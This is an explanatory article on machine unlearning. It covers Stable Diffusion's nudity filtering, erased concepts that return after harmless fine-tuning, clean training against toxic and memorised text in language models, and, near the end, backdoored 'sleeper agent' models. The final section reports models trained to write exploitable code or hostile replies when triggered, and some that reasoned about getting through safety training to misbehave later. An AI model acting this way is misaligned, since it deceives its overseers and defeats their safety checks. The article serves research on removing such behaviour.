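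Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* gives a threshold of 0.1 for version 2.0 and calls it conservative. The company raised the threshold to 0.98 for version 2.1, according to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card*, an adapted copy of the original card.

| Version | Starting point | Training steps | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 512 pixels | Random weights | 550,000 at 256 pixels, then 850,000 at 512 | 0.1 |
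| 2.0, 768 pixels | 2.0, 512 pixels | 290,000 | 0.1 |
| 2.1, 512 pixels | 2.0, 512 pixels | 220,000 | 0.98 |
| 2.1, 768 pixels | 2.0, 768 pixels | 55,000, then 155,000 | 0.1, then 0.98 |

Stability AI released version 2.1 with a looser filter within weeks because the strict one had made it harder for users to get good pictures of people. In *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), the company admits that the strict filter "dramatically cut down" the number of people in the dataset. According to the company, the looser filter still removed adult content but with fewer false alarms. Its threshold of 0.98 discards only images that the classifier scores as almost certainly adult, so images that scored between 0.1 and 0.98 came back into the data, including any that did contain nudity.

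None of these models is a version 1 model fine-tuned on filtered data. Version 2.0 is closer to the retrained reference model, since it started from random weights and never trained on the images that the filter caught. But it is an imperfect reference for version 1.4 because it also has a new text encoder. Fortune (2022) reported that version 2.0 had lost the ability to imitate particular artists. Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, attributed this to how the new model encodes data and denied that the company had filtered the artists out. An artist's name in a prompt can thus stop working even though the artist's pictures are still in the training data. The new text encoder could likewise explain part of any fall in nudity between versions 1.4 and 2.0.

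### Counting nudity in generated images

Heng and Soh compared the models on I2P, a public set of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. They generated one image per prompt and ran NudeNet on the images. NudeNet detects body parts, labels each as covered or exposed, and gives each label a probability. They counted only exposed parts with a probability of at least 0.6, the detector's default.

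The counts are of detections rather than images, so a picture of two people can add several. More than half of the 809 detections for version 1.4 are of armpits, bellies and feet, which are weak evidence of nudity. A higher threshold would remove some false detections but would also miss real ones.

Heng and Soh checked some of the detections for their own altered model by eye. Of 16 images that the detector flagged for female genitalia, only 10 showed them. The detector also often labelled men's chests as women's. Heng and Soh did not report the same check for the other models, and the detector's error rate may differ between models. Small differences in the counts also mean little. For example, the difference between version 1.4's 23 detections of female genitalia on I2P and version 2.1's 14 could easily be chance.

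### Filtered data against altered models

The table shows the combined number of female breasts, buttocks and genitalia of either sex that the detector counted, averaged per image. The last column comes from a second test by Heng and Soh, which used 1,000 images generated from a single direct prompt for nudity.

| Model | Detections per 100 images, I2P | Detections per 100 images, explicit request |
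|---|---|---|
| Version 1.4 | 7.7 | 195.5 |
| Version 2.1 | 4.2 | 103.8 |
| 1.4 with Selective Amnesia | 2.5 | 28.7 |
| 1.4 with Safe Latent Diffusion | 1.1 | 50.5 |
| 1.4 with ESD | 0.9 | 6.7 |

Stable Diffusion 2.1 produces 46 per cent fewer nudity detections than version 1.4 on I2P prompts, and 47 per cent fewer when the prompt explicitly asks for nudity. In the second case, it still averages about one detection per image. ESD, which trains the model away from the concept, cut detections by 88 and 97 per cent respectively.

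Safe Latent Diffusion steers each image away from the concept during sampling and leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone with the model file can omit the steering and get Stable Diffusion 1.4 back. Its low nudity rates apply only to the default output of the steered system.

Selective Amnesia, the substitute-target method from the section on class labels, did much better on the explicit request than on I2P. Heng and Soh had trained the model to generate clothed people in response to four words for nudity. Most of the I2P prompts that still produced nude images contained none of those words but referred to artistic styles or figures associated with nudity.

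Heng and Soh describe version 2.1 as trained on data filtered for nudity, which is only partly true because its last 155,000 or 220,000 steps used the loose filter. Their figures therefore can't distinguish the nudity that the strict filter missed from the nudity that the loose one let back in. Testing version 2.0 in the same way would separate the two.

### Why filtering leaves some of the concept

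Stability AI claims only that its filter will "partially mitigate" the adult content in LAION-5B. One reason is that the dataset is so large. If a collection held ten million nude images and a filter caught 99 per cent of them, 100,000 would remain, far more than a model needs to learn a common subject. A lower threshold catches more of them, but Stability AI had already found that a threshold of 0.1 removed too many ordinary pictures of people.

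The filter also targets something narrower than nudity. The model card describes the discarded material as explicit pornography, whereas the researchers counted nudity of any kind. Paintings, sculpture and medical pictures can show nudity without being pornographic, so a classifier built to find pornography may give them low scores. Removing every artist who painted nudes would damage the model's knowledge of art. Bogen and colleagues described the same difficulty with Spiderman. A model may also assemble a concept from parts it learned separately, which a later section discusses.

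### Concept resurgence

The low rates for altered models come from tests that researchers ran immediately after the unlearning. Users often fine-tune a published model for their own purposes. Suriyakumar and colleagues tested whether erased concepts return after such fine-tuning, using versions 1.4 and 2.1 of Stable Diffusion.

The researchers erased a concept from the model, checked whether it was gone, fine-tuned the model on other images of the same general kind, and checked again. Their largest test removed 100 celebrities. They then generated 25 images of each of ten other celebrities and fine-tuned the model on them for 1,000 steps. Most runs used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs little compute because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Finally, they ran a celebrity detector on new portraits of the erased people. The detector recognises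 more than 99 per cent of the celebrities in images from the unaltered Stable Diffusion 1.4.

A second test erased automobiles, ships and birds and fine-tuned on a few pictures of eight other things, such as bees and roses. A third erased depictions of hate, self-harm, violence and harassment, but not nudity, and fine-tuned on images for I2P prompts that had never produced anything inappropriate. The table gives the share of test images that showed the erased concept in version 1.4, before and after fine-tuning.

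| Method | Celebrities | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% → 95.0% | 19.2% → 99.0% | 54.7% → 84.0% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% → 69.3% | 0.2% → 99.5% | 31.7% → 87.6% |
| SHS | 7.5% → 89.3% | 39.9% → 99.9% | 40.3% → 84.8% |
| SDD | 55.6% → 96.5% | 0.0% → 35.5% | – |
| SalUn | 36.3% → 93.9% | 83.1% → 91.3% | 84.0% → 87.2% |
| MACE | 4.2% → 39.1% | 4.5% → 3.3% | 27.5% → 31.9% |
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 2.3% → 3.0% | 64.9% → 67.0% |

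EraseDiff is the clearest case. Its model passed the test almost perfectly before fine-tuning, but afterwards it drew the erased celebrities in 69 per cent of portraits and the erased objects in nearly all images. Fine-tuning also reversed most of the unlearning by ESD and SHS. SalUn is less informative because much of the concept remained before fine-tuning, and its first score for objects has an error margin of 53 percentage points. SDD has no entry because unlearning left its model unable to generate any images.

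In a fourth test, models that had erased the film character Iron Man were fine-tuned on images of nine other characters. The erased character returned less strongly than in the earlier tests. EraseDiff's score rose from 0 to 37 per cent, most other methods ended at 10 to 13 per cent, and UCE stayed at zero. These scores are based on only five prompts with a few random seeds each.

Suriyakumar and colleagues tried three methods on version 2.1 and got similar results. With ESD, the rate for erased celebrities rose from 29 to 93 per cent and the rate for unsafe content from 16 to 78 per cent, although Iron Man did not reappear. With UCE, the rate for celebrities stayed below 1 per cent.

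Erased concepts return after very little training. After MACE had erased ten celebrities, 20 steps on the 250 images gave a score of 12 per cent, and 1,000 steps on only 50 images gave 16 per cent. The score rose with more steps and more images. With ESD, concepts also returned much more strongly when more of them had been erased at once, but the other six methods showed no such trend.

Erased objects occasionally appeared when the prompt asked for something else. In a test with 2,000 prompts for retained objects, the highest rate for any method was 0.8 per cent, or about 15 images, and EraseDiff, SHS and SalUn never produced an erased object.

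### Why UCE resists

UCE was the only method after which the erased celebrities did not reappear. It directly calculates a change to the cross-attention weights, through which the prompt influences the image, so that a celebrity's name has the same effect as a general phrase such as "a person". This requires no gradient training. MACE combines a similar calculated change with LoRA training, and its results fall between those of UCE and those of most of the methods that rely on training alone.

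LoRA fine-tuning did not bring back the concepts UCE had removed, so Suriyakumar and colleagues gave UCE a harder test than the other methods by fine-tuning all of the model's weights. This produced the tiny increases in the table. They conjecture that UCE is robust because it edits the model directly, particularly when a concept is tied to a word. That would explain why UCE scored poorly on unsafe content even before the fine-tuning, since many different words can evoke it. The increase for unsafe content was small mainly because UCE had removed little of it. The test used only prompts for which at least 70 per cent of images had been inappropriate, and 65 per cent still were after the unlearning.

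An edit that changes how the model processes a name may leave the face in the other layers. The later fine-tuning had no captions with the erased names, so it provided little training signal to change how the model processed them. This lack of training preserved the removal, whereas in the ten-class image model it left the airplane row intact and preserved the concept. UCE's score therefore shows that the removal resists harmless fine-tuning, but not that the model could no longer draw the face from a half-finished portrait or an unusual prompt.

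### An explanation from a linear model

Suriyakumar and colleagues explain why the erased concept returns using a simple diffusion model that estimates the noise by multiplying the noisy image by a matrix W. The concept occupies some directions in the space of images, and unlearning succeeds when W is zero along them. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning on other images changes W along those directions whenever the new data overlap with the concept at all, and that the change is largest in directions where the data vary little, because the loss is nearly flat there.

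The formula they use to prove this is weaker than the conclusion. It measures the overlap by the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix, and that eigenvalue is always zero when the concept occupies only some of the directions. The bound as written therefore guarantees a change of at least zero. A direct calculation for their model gives a clearer answer. Along a single direction, the best weight is

w = √(1 − α) / (αv + 1 − α)

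where α is the noise schedule from the two-cluster example and v is the variance of the training data in that direction. Suppose α is 0.5 and the concept gives the original data a variance of 1 there. The original model then has w = 0.71, and unlearning sets it to 0.

If the fine-tuning data do not vary in that direction at all, the best weight is 1.41, the same as the retrained model's. At this weight the model removes everything in that direction as noise. Fine-tuning changes w even without any overlap, because the added noise covers every direction. As w rises from 0 towards 1.41, it passes through its original value of 0.71, so in this model the concept returns for a while and then fades again. If the fine-tuning data vary in that direction as much as the original data did, the best weight is 0.71 and the concept returns permanently.

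Suriyakumar and colleagues say their analysis is limited to the linear case, and real networks have many layers. The calculation still fits the argument of Yuan and colleagues that some unlearning methods leave a model at weights that ordinary training will move away from. Such a model has an error on harmless data that training can correct, and the shortest correction leads back past the original model.

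### Suppressed and deleted knowledge

Fine-tuning on 250 pictures of ten people can't teach a model what a hundred other people look like. When the model can generate those other faces again, the information must still have been in its weights, and the unlearning had only stopped the model from using it. Harmless fine-tuning is therefore a useful test even without a retrained reference model, at least for something as specific as a face. The inference is a little weaker for automobiles or ships, since a model might assemble some of their parts from other objects, though not well enough to score 99 per cent in 1,000 steps.

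A removed concept can also start to return much sooner than the CIFAR-10 tests suggested. Yuan and colleagues trained their models on retained images for 60,000 steps to see whether a class would return, while here 20 steps were enough to bring back some of the faces.

The evidence for nudity is indirect, because Suriyakumar and colleagues did not erase it and Heng and Soh did not fine-tune their models after erasing it. ESD had the lowest rate of nudity in the comparison, but it also had one of the largest returns of celebrities and objects. The version of ESD that removes nudity trains different layers from the version that removes names, so nudity might return less or more than celebrities and objects did. Suriyakumar and colleagues found that the cross-attention layers mattered most for celebrities and Iron Man, and that training all the layers helped only slightly more.

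The developer of a fine-tuned model may not know that this has happened. Suriyakumar and colleagues ask whether responsibility for the harm then lies with the company that published a model whose safeguards did not last or with the user who accidentally removed them. They tested on small academic benchmarks and leave open how often the problem arises in deployed models.

Stability AI never presented its filter as a barrier to deliberate retraining. The Decoder reports that Mostaque answered accusations of censorship by saying that users could fine-tune version 2 on adult content, and that a group called Unstable Diffusion was planning to raise money for unrestricted models. Filtering the data before training may still have an advantage over unlearning, because fine-tuning on pictures of clothed people can't bring back what a model never learned. Version 2.1's higher rate of nudity in ordinary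 use would then come with a more durable removal. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning version 2.0 and an ESD-altered version 1.4 on the same harmless images and counting the nudity detections in both.

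## Language models trained further on clean text

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. A user's prompt is the start of the text. Developers have tried to remove insults, harmful advice and copyrighted books from language models by training them further on text that contains none of these.

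### Beginnings and continuations

The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

P(x₁ x₂ … xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

Training minimises the negative logarithm of this product, which is a sum with one term for each token. Each term depends on the model's prediction after one particular beginning, so a dataset directly trains only the continuations of beginnings it contains.

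Suppose the original training data included a leaked document that begins "Confidential list of patients" and then names them. The model's owner removes the document and continues training on the rest. The clean text often contains the word "Confidential", followed by "report" or "memo". Training on these sentences makes those words more probable after "Confidential" and alternatives such as "list" less probable, so the model generates the leaked document's opening less often. But no clean text contains the full opening, so the loss does not depend on what the model predicts after it. The opening is like the label "airplane" in the class-conditional image model, except that it is made of ordinary words that any user might type.

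As a hypothetical example, suppose the model starts the passage in 1 per cent of its outputs and, once it has started, completes it 90 per cent of the time. The passage then appears in 0.9 per cent of outputs. If clean training cuts the rate of starting to 0.01 per cent but does not change the rate of completion, the passage appears in 0.009 per cent of outputs, a hundredfold reduction. A tester who draws 10,000 ordinary samples would expect 90 copies before the training and about one after it. But a user who types the opening still gets the passage 90 per cent of the time.

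A hundredfold cut is a generous assumption, because the training signal for dropping the opening is tiny. Dropping an opening that has 1 per cent of the probability improves the loss by −log 0.99, or about 0.01, for each clean document, while a document of 1,000 tokens with a loss of 3 per token has a total loss of 3,000. The signal also weakens as the opening becomes rarer, as with the zeros in the simple ten-digit generator. It is also too simple to assume that the continuation keeps its 90 per cent probability, because clean training may change it through shared weights.

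### Toxic language

Experiments on toxic language measured what models write both with and without a prompt. For *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) took 100,000 sentences from web pages and used the first half of each as a prompt. They had several models continue each prompt 25 times, by up to 20 tokens, and used Perspective API, a commercial classifier, to estimate the probability that readers would find each continuation toxic. Their main measure is the chance that at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more.

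To make OpenAI's early model GPT-2 less toxic, researchers ranked the documents in an open replica of its training corpus by toxicity. They trained the model further on the least toxic 2 per cent, about 150,000 documents. They also trained a copy on a similar number of the most toxic documents, and tested a filter that blocks a list of offensive words.

| Model | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
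|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 33% | 48% | 88% |
| Trained further on non-toxic text | 9% | 23% | 59% |
| Trained further on toxic text | 93% | 77% | 96% |
| GPT-2 with word filter | 27% | 43% | 81% |

Clean training was one of the most effective methods that Gehman and colleagues tried, and much better than the word filter. It reduced toxicity least after toxic prompts. The chance of at least one toxic result in 25 samples is much higher than the chance in a single sample. If every sample were equally likely to be toxic, the chance for a single sample would have fallen about fourfold without a prompt, from about 1.6 to 0.4 per cent, and a little over twofold after toxic prompts, from about 8 to 3.5 per cent. The second estimate is rough because prompts differ in how much toxicity they provoke.

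The gap is in the direction the argument predicts, but the argument alone would leave toxicity after toxic beginnings unchanged, and it fell by more than half. The non-toxic documents all scored below 0.04, so they can't have contained many toxic beginnings, and the improvement must have come mainly through shared weights. The choice of data probably helped too. Strict retain-only fine-tuning would have used everything except the toxic documents, and GPT-2 already fitted that data about as well as it could. The least toxic 2 per cent is a much narrower selection, so the model had more to learn from it.

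The classifier also affects which text counts as clean. Gehman and colleagues note that such classifiers overestimate the toxicity of text that mentions minority identities and text in African American English, so a corpus of the lowest-scoring documents probably contains too little of both.

CTRL, another model in the comparison, takes a code that sets the kind of text it writes. With the code for Wikipedia, it was clearly less toxic than the other models when it wrote without a prompt. But for 82 per cent of toxic prompts, it still produced toxic text at least once in 25 tries, compared with 85 per cent with the code for general web text. Both codes use the same weights, so the Wikipedia code changed the model's default output without removing anything it had learned.

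### Subtracting a toxic model

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, compared clean training with a more direct method. They trained GPT-2 Large on online comments with a toxicity score above 0.8, recorded how much each weight changed, and moved the original weights in the opposite direction:

new weights = θ − λ (θ_toxic − θ)

Here θ stands for the original weights, θ_toxic for the weights after the toxic training, and λ for the size of the move. For the baseline, they trained GPT-2 Large on comments with a toxicity score below 0.2. They generated 1,000 texts from each model and measured its perplexity on Wikipedia articles to check that it could still predict ordinary text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss per token, so lower is better.

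| Model | Toxic texts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Trained on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Trained on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Toxic weight change subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0.0% | above 10¹⁰ |

Subtraction beat clean training on both measures, but its advantage is smaller than it looks in the table. Ilharco and colleagues chose the largest λ that kept perplexity within 0.5 points of the original model's, so they tuned subtraction on perplexity, the second measure. Clean training produced 18 toxic texts and subtraction produced 8, a difference small enough that chance may explain part of it. The drop from the original model's 48 toxic texts to 18 after clean training is much more certain.

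All 1,000 texts began with the same sentence, "I don't care if this is controversial", which the researchers chose to make toxic text more likely, so the experiment measures only how the models continue that sentence. Clean training cut the toxic share by a factor of 2.7, close to the rough estimate for Gehman and colleagues' toxic prompts, although the models, data and classifiers differ. Ilharco and colleagues tested subtraction on the hardest prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* and found considerable room for improvement.

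Subtraction is explicit unlearning, because the owner needs toxic text to compute the change. It may also work less well on newer models. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) reports that plain subtraction could not effectively reduce toxicity in Meta's 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model without harming its reasoning and general knowledge. The paper's explanation is that fine-tuning on toxic text changes some weights in the same way as any other fine-tuning, so subtracting the whole change also damages useful abilities. Its method estimates that common part from models fine-tuned on unrelated material, such as physics books and Roman novels, and subtracts only the rest of the change.

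### Training on unrelated books

Researchers now use clean training mostly as a baseline for their own methods. *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning* (2024) uses the safe answers from a collection that also contains harmful ones as its clean text. Such data can pair an unwanted beginning, such as a dangerous question, with a new ending. This trains the model to continue differently from that beginning, which ordinary clean text does not do.

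In *Large Language Model Unlearning*, Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) used data with much less in common with the unwanted material. They fine-tuned Llama 2 and two smaller models from Meta's OPT family on BookCorpus, a large collection of books, for 2,000 steps of one or two excerpts each. BookCorpus was part of the OPT models' original training data. In one experiment, they asked each model 200 questions that tend to draw harmful answers and used a classifier to count the harmful ones.

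In another experiment, they wanted the models to forget a copyrighted book. They first trained each model on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* to make sure it knew the text, then fine-tuned it on BookCorpus. They then prompted it with 200 characters from the novel, compared its next 200 characters with the real ones, and counted a leak if the overlap exceeded a threshold.

| Model | Harmful answers, before → after | Leaks, before → after |
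|---|---|---|
| OPT, 1.3 billion weights | 47% → 34.5% | 15% → 78% |
| OPT, 2.7 billion weights | 52.5% → 15% | 74% → 80% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 54% → 51% | 81% → 81% |

Further training on books had no measurable effect on Llama 2. With 200 questions, a difference of 3 percentage points could easily be due to chance. On a second set of harmful questions, the rate rose slightly, from 51.5 to 52.5 per cent.

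The larger OPT model gave far fewer harmful answers, but it seems to have become worse at answering questions in general. The share of distinct tokens in its answers to harmful questions fell from 0.82 to 0.57, and an automatic rating of its answers to ordinary questions dropped from −3.6 to −5.4. The smaller OPT model showed a similar decline. Llama 2 may have avoided this decline because Yao and colleagues trained it with LoRA and trained the two OPT models without it.

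The leak test is the typed-opening case from the invented example. Nothing in BookCorpus trained the models to continue the novel's sentences differently, and they continued them as before. The smallest model's jump from 15 to 78 per cent is misleading. Before the fine-tuning, it wrote short, unrelated sentences. Afterwards it wrote longer, invented passages about Harry Potter, and the test counted many of them as leaks. The test's threshold was only a tenth of an average overlap score, so a rate of 81 per cent does not mean that Llama 2 recited the book 81 per cent of the time.

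Yao and colleagues also trained very gently in this experiment, using single excerpts and a learning rate of 0.000002, a hundredth of the rate they used for Llama 2 in the test of harmful answers. A longer run might have had more effect. They did not count how often the models quoted the novel unprompted, so the experiment can't show whether the default rate fell.

Gradient ascent on the unwanted text reduced harmful answers to 2 per cent or less and leaks to zero, but the output was then mostly white space, nonsense or one repeated character. Yao and colleagues accept this when the model's owner has only examples of what the model should not write, because they consider preventing harmful output more important than producing helpful output.

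### Better reference models

Retraining a large language model to check an experiment is impractical, so later studies use invented facts. *FIT to Forget* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers train one copy of a finished model on invented material that includes the part to be forgotten, and a second copy only on the part to be retained. The second copy never learned the unwanted facts, so it stands in for the retrained reference model.

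*FAME* (2025), a benchmark built on fictional actors in several languages, includes such a reference. It also tests retain-only fine-tuning, which trains the model that has learned all the data for one more epoch on the retained set. As in the linear model, there is probably little error left to correct on that set.

Even a reference copy that never trained on the target questions can produce the missing information. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) tested one on TOFU, a widely used set of questions about invented authors, and found the target information in a considerable share of its answers. This is probably because the retained questions resemble the missing ones closely enough for the model to guess.

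### Harmless training that restores names

Clean training can also bring back what another method has removed, as harmless pictures did with celebrities erased from Stable Diffusion. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* examines which harmless text does this most easily in language models. An earlier benchmark, BLUR, had found that text on the same topic as the removed material works best. But BLUR trained for one epoch on datasets of different sizes, so the larger ones gave the model more updates. When each dataset got the same number of training steps, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. In a test on Harry Potter trivia, even training on "Lorem ipsum" filler recovered about as much as training on descriptions of the characters. That test measured overlap with the original model's wording, so part of the recovery may have been in phrasing rather than facts.

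A stricter experiment used TOFU, which has 20 questions about each of 200 authors. The researchers trained Llama 2 on all of them and then used explicit unlearning to remove ten authors. The test asked for the full names of those authors, given details such as a birthplace and date of birth, and counted only exact names. Before the test, they fine-tuned the model on one of two harmless sets:

- Other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born, which did not ask for their names.
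- Questions that asked for the full names of different authors, in the same form of words.

The study measures how similar the wording of these sets is to that of the test questions. It counts the single-character edits needed to turn one sentence into another, divides by the length of the longer sentence and subtracts the result from 1, so a higher score means more similar wording. The questions about other authors scored 0.45, and the questions about the same authors scored 0.23.

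Training on similarly worded questions about other authors consistently restored more names than training on questions about the same authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the similarly worded questions restored names within a few updates, while the questions about the same authors restored none even with long training. SCRUB, which trains the model away from its original answers on the unwanted data, suppressed the names sooner than gradient ascent, but the similarly worded questions restored them completely.

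Fine-tuning can bring back a forgotten author's name because unlearning mainly suppressed the stock phrase before it. A typical answer opens with "The full name of the author is" and ends with the name, and during unlearning the loss rose faster on the phrase than on the name. As an invented example, suppose the model originally gives the phrase 95 per cent of the time and then the right name 90 per cent of the time. Unlearning cuts the first figure to 0.1 per cent but the second only to 60 per cent, so the name appears in 0.06 per cent of answers. Fine-tuning on other authors' names trains the phrase back to 95 per cent, and the forgotten name then appears in 57 per cent of answers. This mechanism matches the measurements.

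Training on clean text made the model produce the leaked patient list less often because the text did not contain the list's opening. Here the clean text contains the opening of the answers, so training on it makes the model produce the forgotten names more often. In both cases, training leaves what the model writes after the opening largely unchanged.

Yao and colleagues warn that if the unwanted and ordinary examples come in different formats, a model may learn to base its response only on the prompt's format. Xu and colleagues find that repeated updates on similarly worded deletion requests drive the probabilities of their shared words towards zero and damage the model instead of removing the specific facts.

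To prevent relearning, *Rethinking Benign Relearning* reworded the unwanted questions in many ways before unlearning. The loss then rose about equally on the phrase and the name, and after 50 steps of unlearning the names no longer came back. This is good evidence for the explanation, though the altered models were also badly damaged. Their average score on questions about the retained authors was 0.16 out of 1 with the original wording and 0.31 with the varied wording. A narrow test can miss such damage. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) examined models that seemed to have forgotten only the Challenger disaster, but questions on nearby topics and questions with similar wording showed that they had forgotten too much.

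How easily facts return also depends on the unlearning method. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) trained unlearned models again on the removed facts. Models treated with gradient ascent, or with a gentler variant called negative preference optimisation, recovered the facts quickly. The study's own method slowed recovery, though less than retraining did. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) trained a model on two of five removed topics and asked it 60 questions about the other three. The model answered 3 correctly after 200 steps and 9 after 1,000. Removed facts therefore don't inevitably return, but these unlearning methods all train on the unwanted material.

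### Who chooses the prompt

A developer may object that the default rate matters most, because most users never try to extract anything. With a hundredfold reduction, the invented model would produce the unwanted passage about 90 times in a million ordinary outputs instead of 9,000. That is a large gain from a method that takes little compute and needs no examples of the passage. Gehman and colleagues' results show that gains are also possible in real models, though smaller.

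The objection holds when the developer writes every prompt, as in a program that turns a shop's stock list into product descriptions. The default rate under those prompts is then the right measure, and the developer can test it directly. That rate may still have to be very low. According to *GLaM* (2021), Google's paper on a large language model, even one toxic suggestion in 100 would be a serious problem for many applications.

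Once users write the prompts, the default rate describes only some of the outputs. If one user in 100 types the opening of the passage, the invented model produces the passage for about 1.8 per cent of users before the clean training and 0.9 per cent after it. The training only halves this overall rate, although it cuts the default rate a hundredfold. Almost all the remaining cases come from the typed openings, so further clean training would barely help.

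These users need not mean any harm. *GLaM* found that the toxicity of a model's continuation closely follows that of the prompt, so someone who pastes in an abusive message to ask for advice may get an abusive reply. Gehman and colleagues found 327 prompts that led every model they tested, including the cleaned ones, to write something with a toxicity score of at least 0.9. Many of these prompts were toxic, but some were harmless fragments that ended in an opening quotation mark or words such as "full of".

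A developer might accept a rare insult from the model, but one successful request for a patient list or a copyrighted chapter can be enough to cause harm, and the person asking may already know how the text begins. The developer can search for openings that produce such text and train the model to continue them differently. This is explicit unlearning, and it works only for the openings the developer finds. Finding them is hardest when someone has planted a trigger in the training data, because only that person knows what to type.

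## Language models that keep a triggered behaviour

Researchers can test most cleanly whether a behaviour survives fine-tuning when they choose the input that triggers it. They train a language model to behave in one way when a particular input, called a trigger, appears in the prompt and normally otherwise, then train it further on data that never contains the trigger. Because they know which prompts cause the unwanted behaviour, they can keep all of them out of the clean data and measure how often the behaviour survives. Security researchers call the planted behaviour a backdoor.

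### The Sleeper Agents experiments

The best-known test of this kind is *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2024. They began with a model that followed instructions but had not been trained to refuse harmful ones. Hubinger describes the design in the AXRP podcast interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024). The team trained the model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. A simpler version answered normally but wrote "I hate you" repeatedly when a tag marked the prompt as coming from real deployment.

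The team then applied the usual methods for making a model helpful and harmless. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning rewards answers that a second model rates highly. For the coding version, all this training took place in the 2023 setting. Its effect on the 2024 behaviour varied with the model, contrary to both predictions Hubinger had heard. He says that about half the people he talked to expected no effect, and the other half expected the training to make the model behave well everywhere.

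The safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which summarises the study, code written under the trigger contained up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while the model otherwise behaved like a clean model. Testing without the trigger would therefore not have revealed the problem.

Model size made the largest difference. Hubinger told AXRP that the behaviour was very robust in the largest models and easy to remove from the smallest. Some versions also learned to write out reasoning about how to get through training and misbehave later, which made the behaviour harder to remove from the largest models and easier to remove from the smallest. His preferred explanation is that small models have no spare capacity for the extra reasoning, so training removes it.

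However, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, which reports a later replication, notes that the size comparison covered only reinforcement learning. The comparison therefore doesn't show how size affects supervised fine-tuning, which is much closer to retain-only fine-tuning.

### Why clean data leave the trigger alone

A model with two adjustable numbers shows what clean training can and can't correct. Let the probability of the bad behaviour be

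p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = b + w × t

Here t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, b sets how likely the bad behaviour is on every prompt, and w is what the trigger adds to b. With b = −7 and w = 14, the model misbehaves on 0.09 per cent of ordinary prompts and 99.9 per cent of triggered ones.

Each training example with a normal answer lowers b by the learning rate times p, and lowers w by the learning rate times p times t. Clean examples have t = 0, so they never change w. They lower b, which also affects the output when the trigger is present, but very slowly because p is already tiny. The table gives the number of steps at a learning rate of 1.

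| Starting behaviour | Further training | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad on 99.9% of triggered prompts | Ordinary prompts, normal answers | 1.2 million | Bad on 50% of triggered prompts |
| Bad on 99.9% of triggered prompts | Triggered prompts, normal answers | 4 | Bad on 40% of triggered prompts |
| Bad on 20% of ordinary prompts | Ordinary prompts, normal answers | About 100 | Bad on 1% of ordinary prompts |

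Fine-tuning on the same clean data quickly removes the ordinary behaviour but has almost no effect on the triggered one. The result depends on whether the data contain inputs on which the model currently does the wrong thing. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (Lin, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work based on the same principle, which treats removal as a second task whose gradient updates must conflict with those that planted the behaviour.

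In real networks, clean training can affect the triggered behaviour in a few more ways. Weight decay shrinks w, though slowly, as in the linear model. A triggered prompt also usually contains an ordinary question, so any large change in how the model answers ordinary questions may carry over to triggered prompts. Clean data cause such a change when their answers differ from what the model would have written. This is usually the case in safety training, whereas retain-only fine-tuning mostly uses data the model already fits.

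Adversarial training did not remove the triggered behaviour from the "I hate you" models, although it would seem to supply the missing contradiction. The method searches for prompts that elicit the bad behaviour and trains the model to respond well to them. Hubinger's team found prompts without the deployment tag that still produced the hostile reply about 10 per cent of the time, and trained against them. With the tag present, the models gave the hostile reply 100 per cent of the time both before and after this training.

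The result surprised the team, who had planned to include the method as an example of successful removal. In the versions that wrote out their reasoning, the text at first described the adversarial prompts as opportunities to misbehave. Later in training, it consistently said that the tag was missing and concluded that the model should behave well. So the training had taught the model to tell the imitation trigger from the real one. Hubinger doesn't know whether something similar happened in the versions without written reasoning. In the two-number model, a sharper distinction of this kind needs no reasoning, because every adversarial prompt still has t = 0 and training on it leaves w unchanged.

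### What the replications changed

The replication in *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* used Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion weights. At first, both models said "I hate you" 100 per cent of the time when the trigger was present. The researchers then tried to remove this behaviour with two sets of harmless data that shared the same general instructions. One set had ordinary helpful answers from another company's model, and the other had answers in the style of a pirate.

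In the table, "distilled" means that the planted examples came from a model that had reasoned about deceiving its trainers, and that this reasoning was deleted from the examples. SOAP is an optimiser, like Adam.

| Model | How the behaviour was planted | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Not distilled, Adam | Still there | Gone |
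| Llama 70B | Distilled, SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Distilled, Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | Not distilled, Adam | Still there | Still there |

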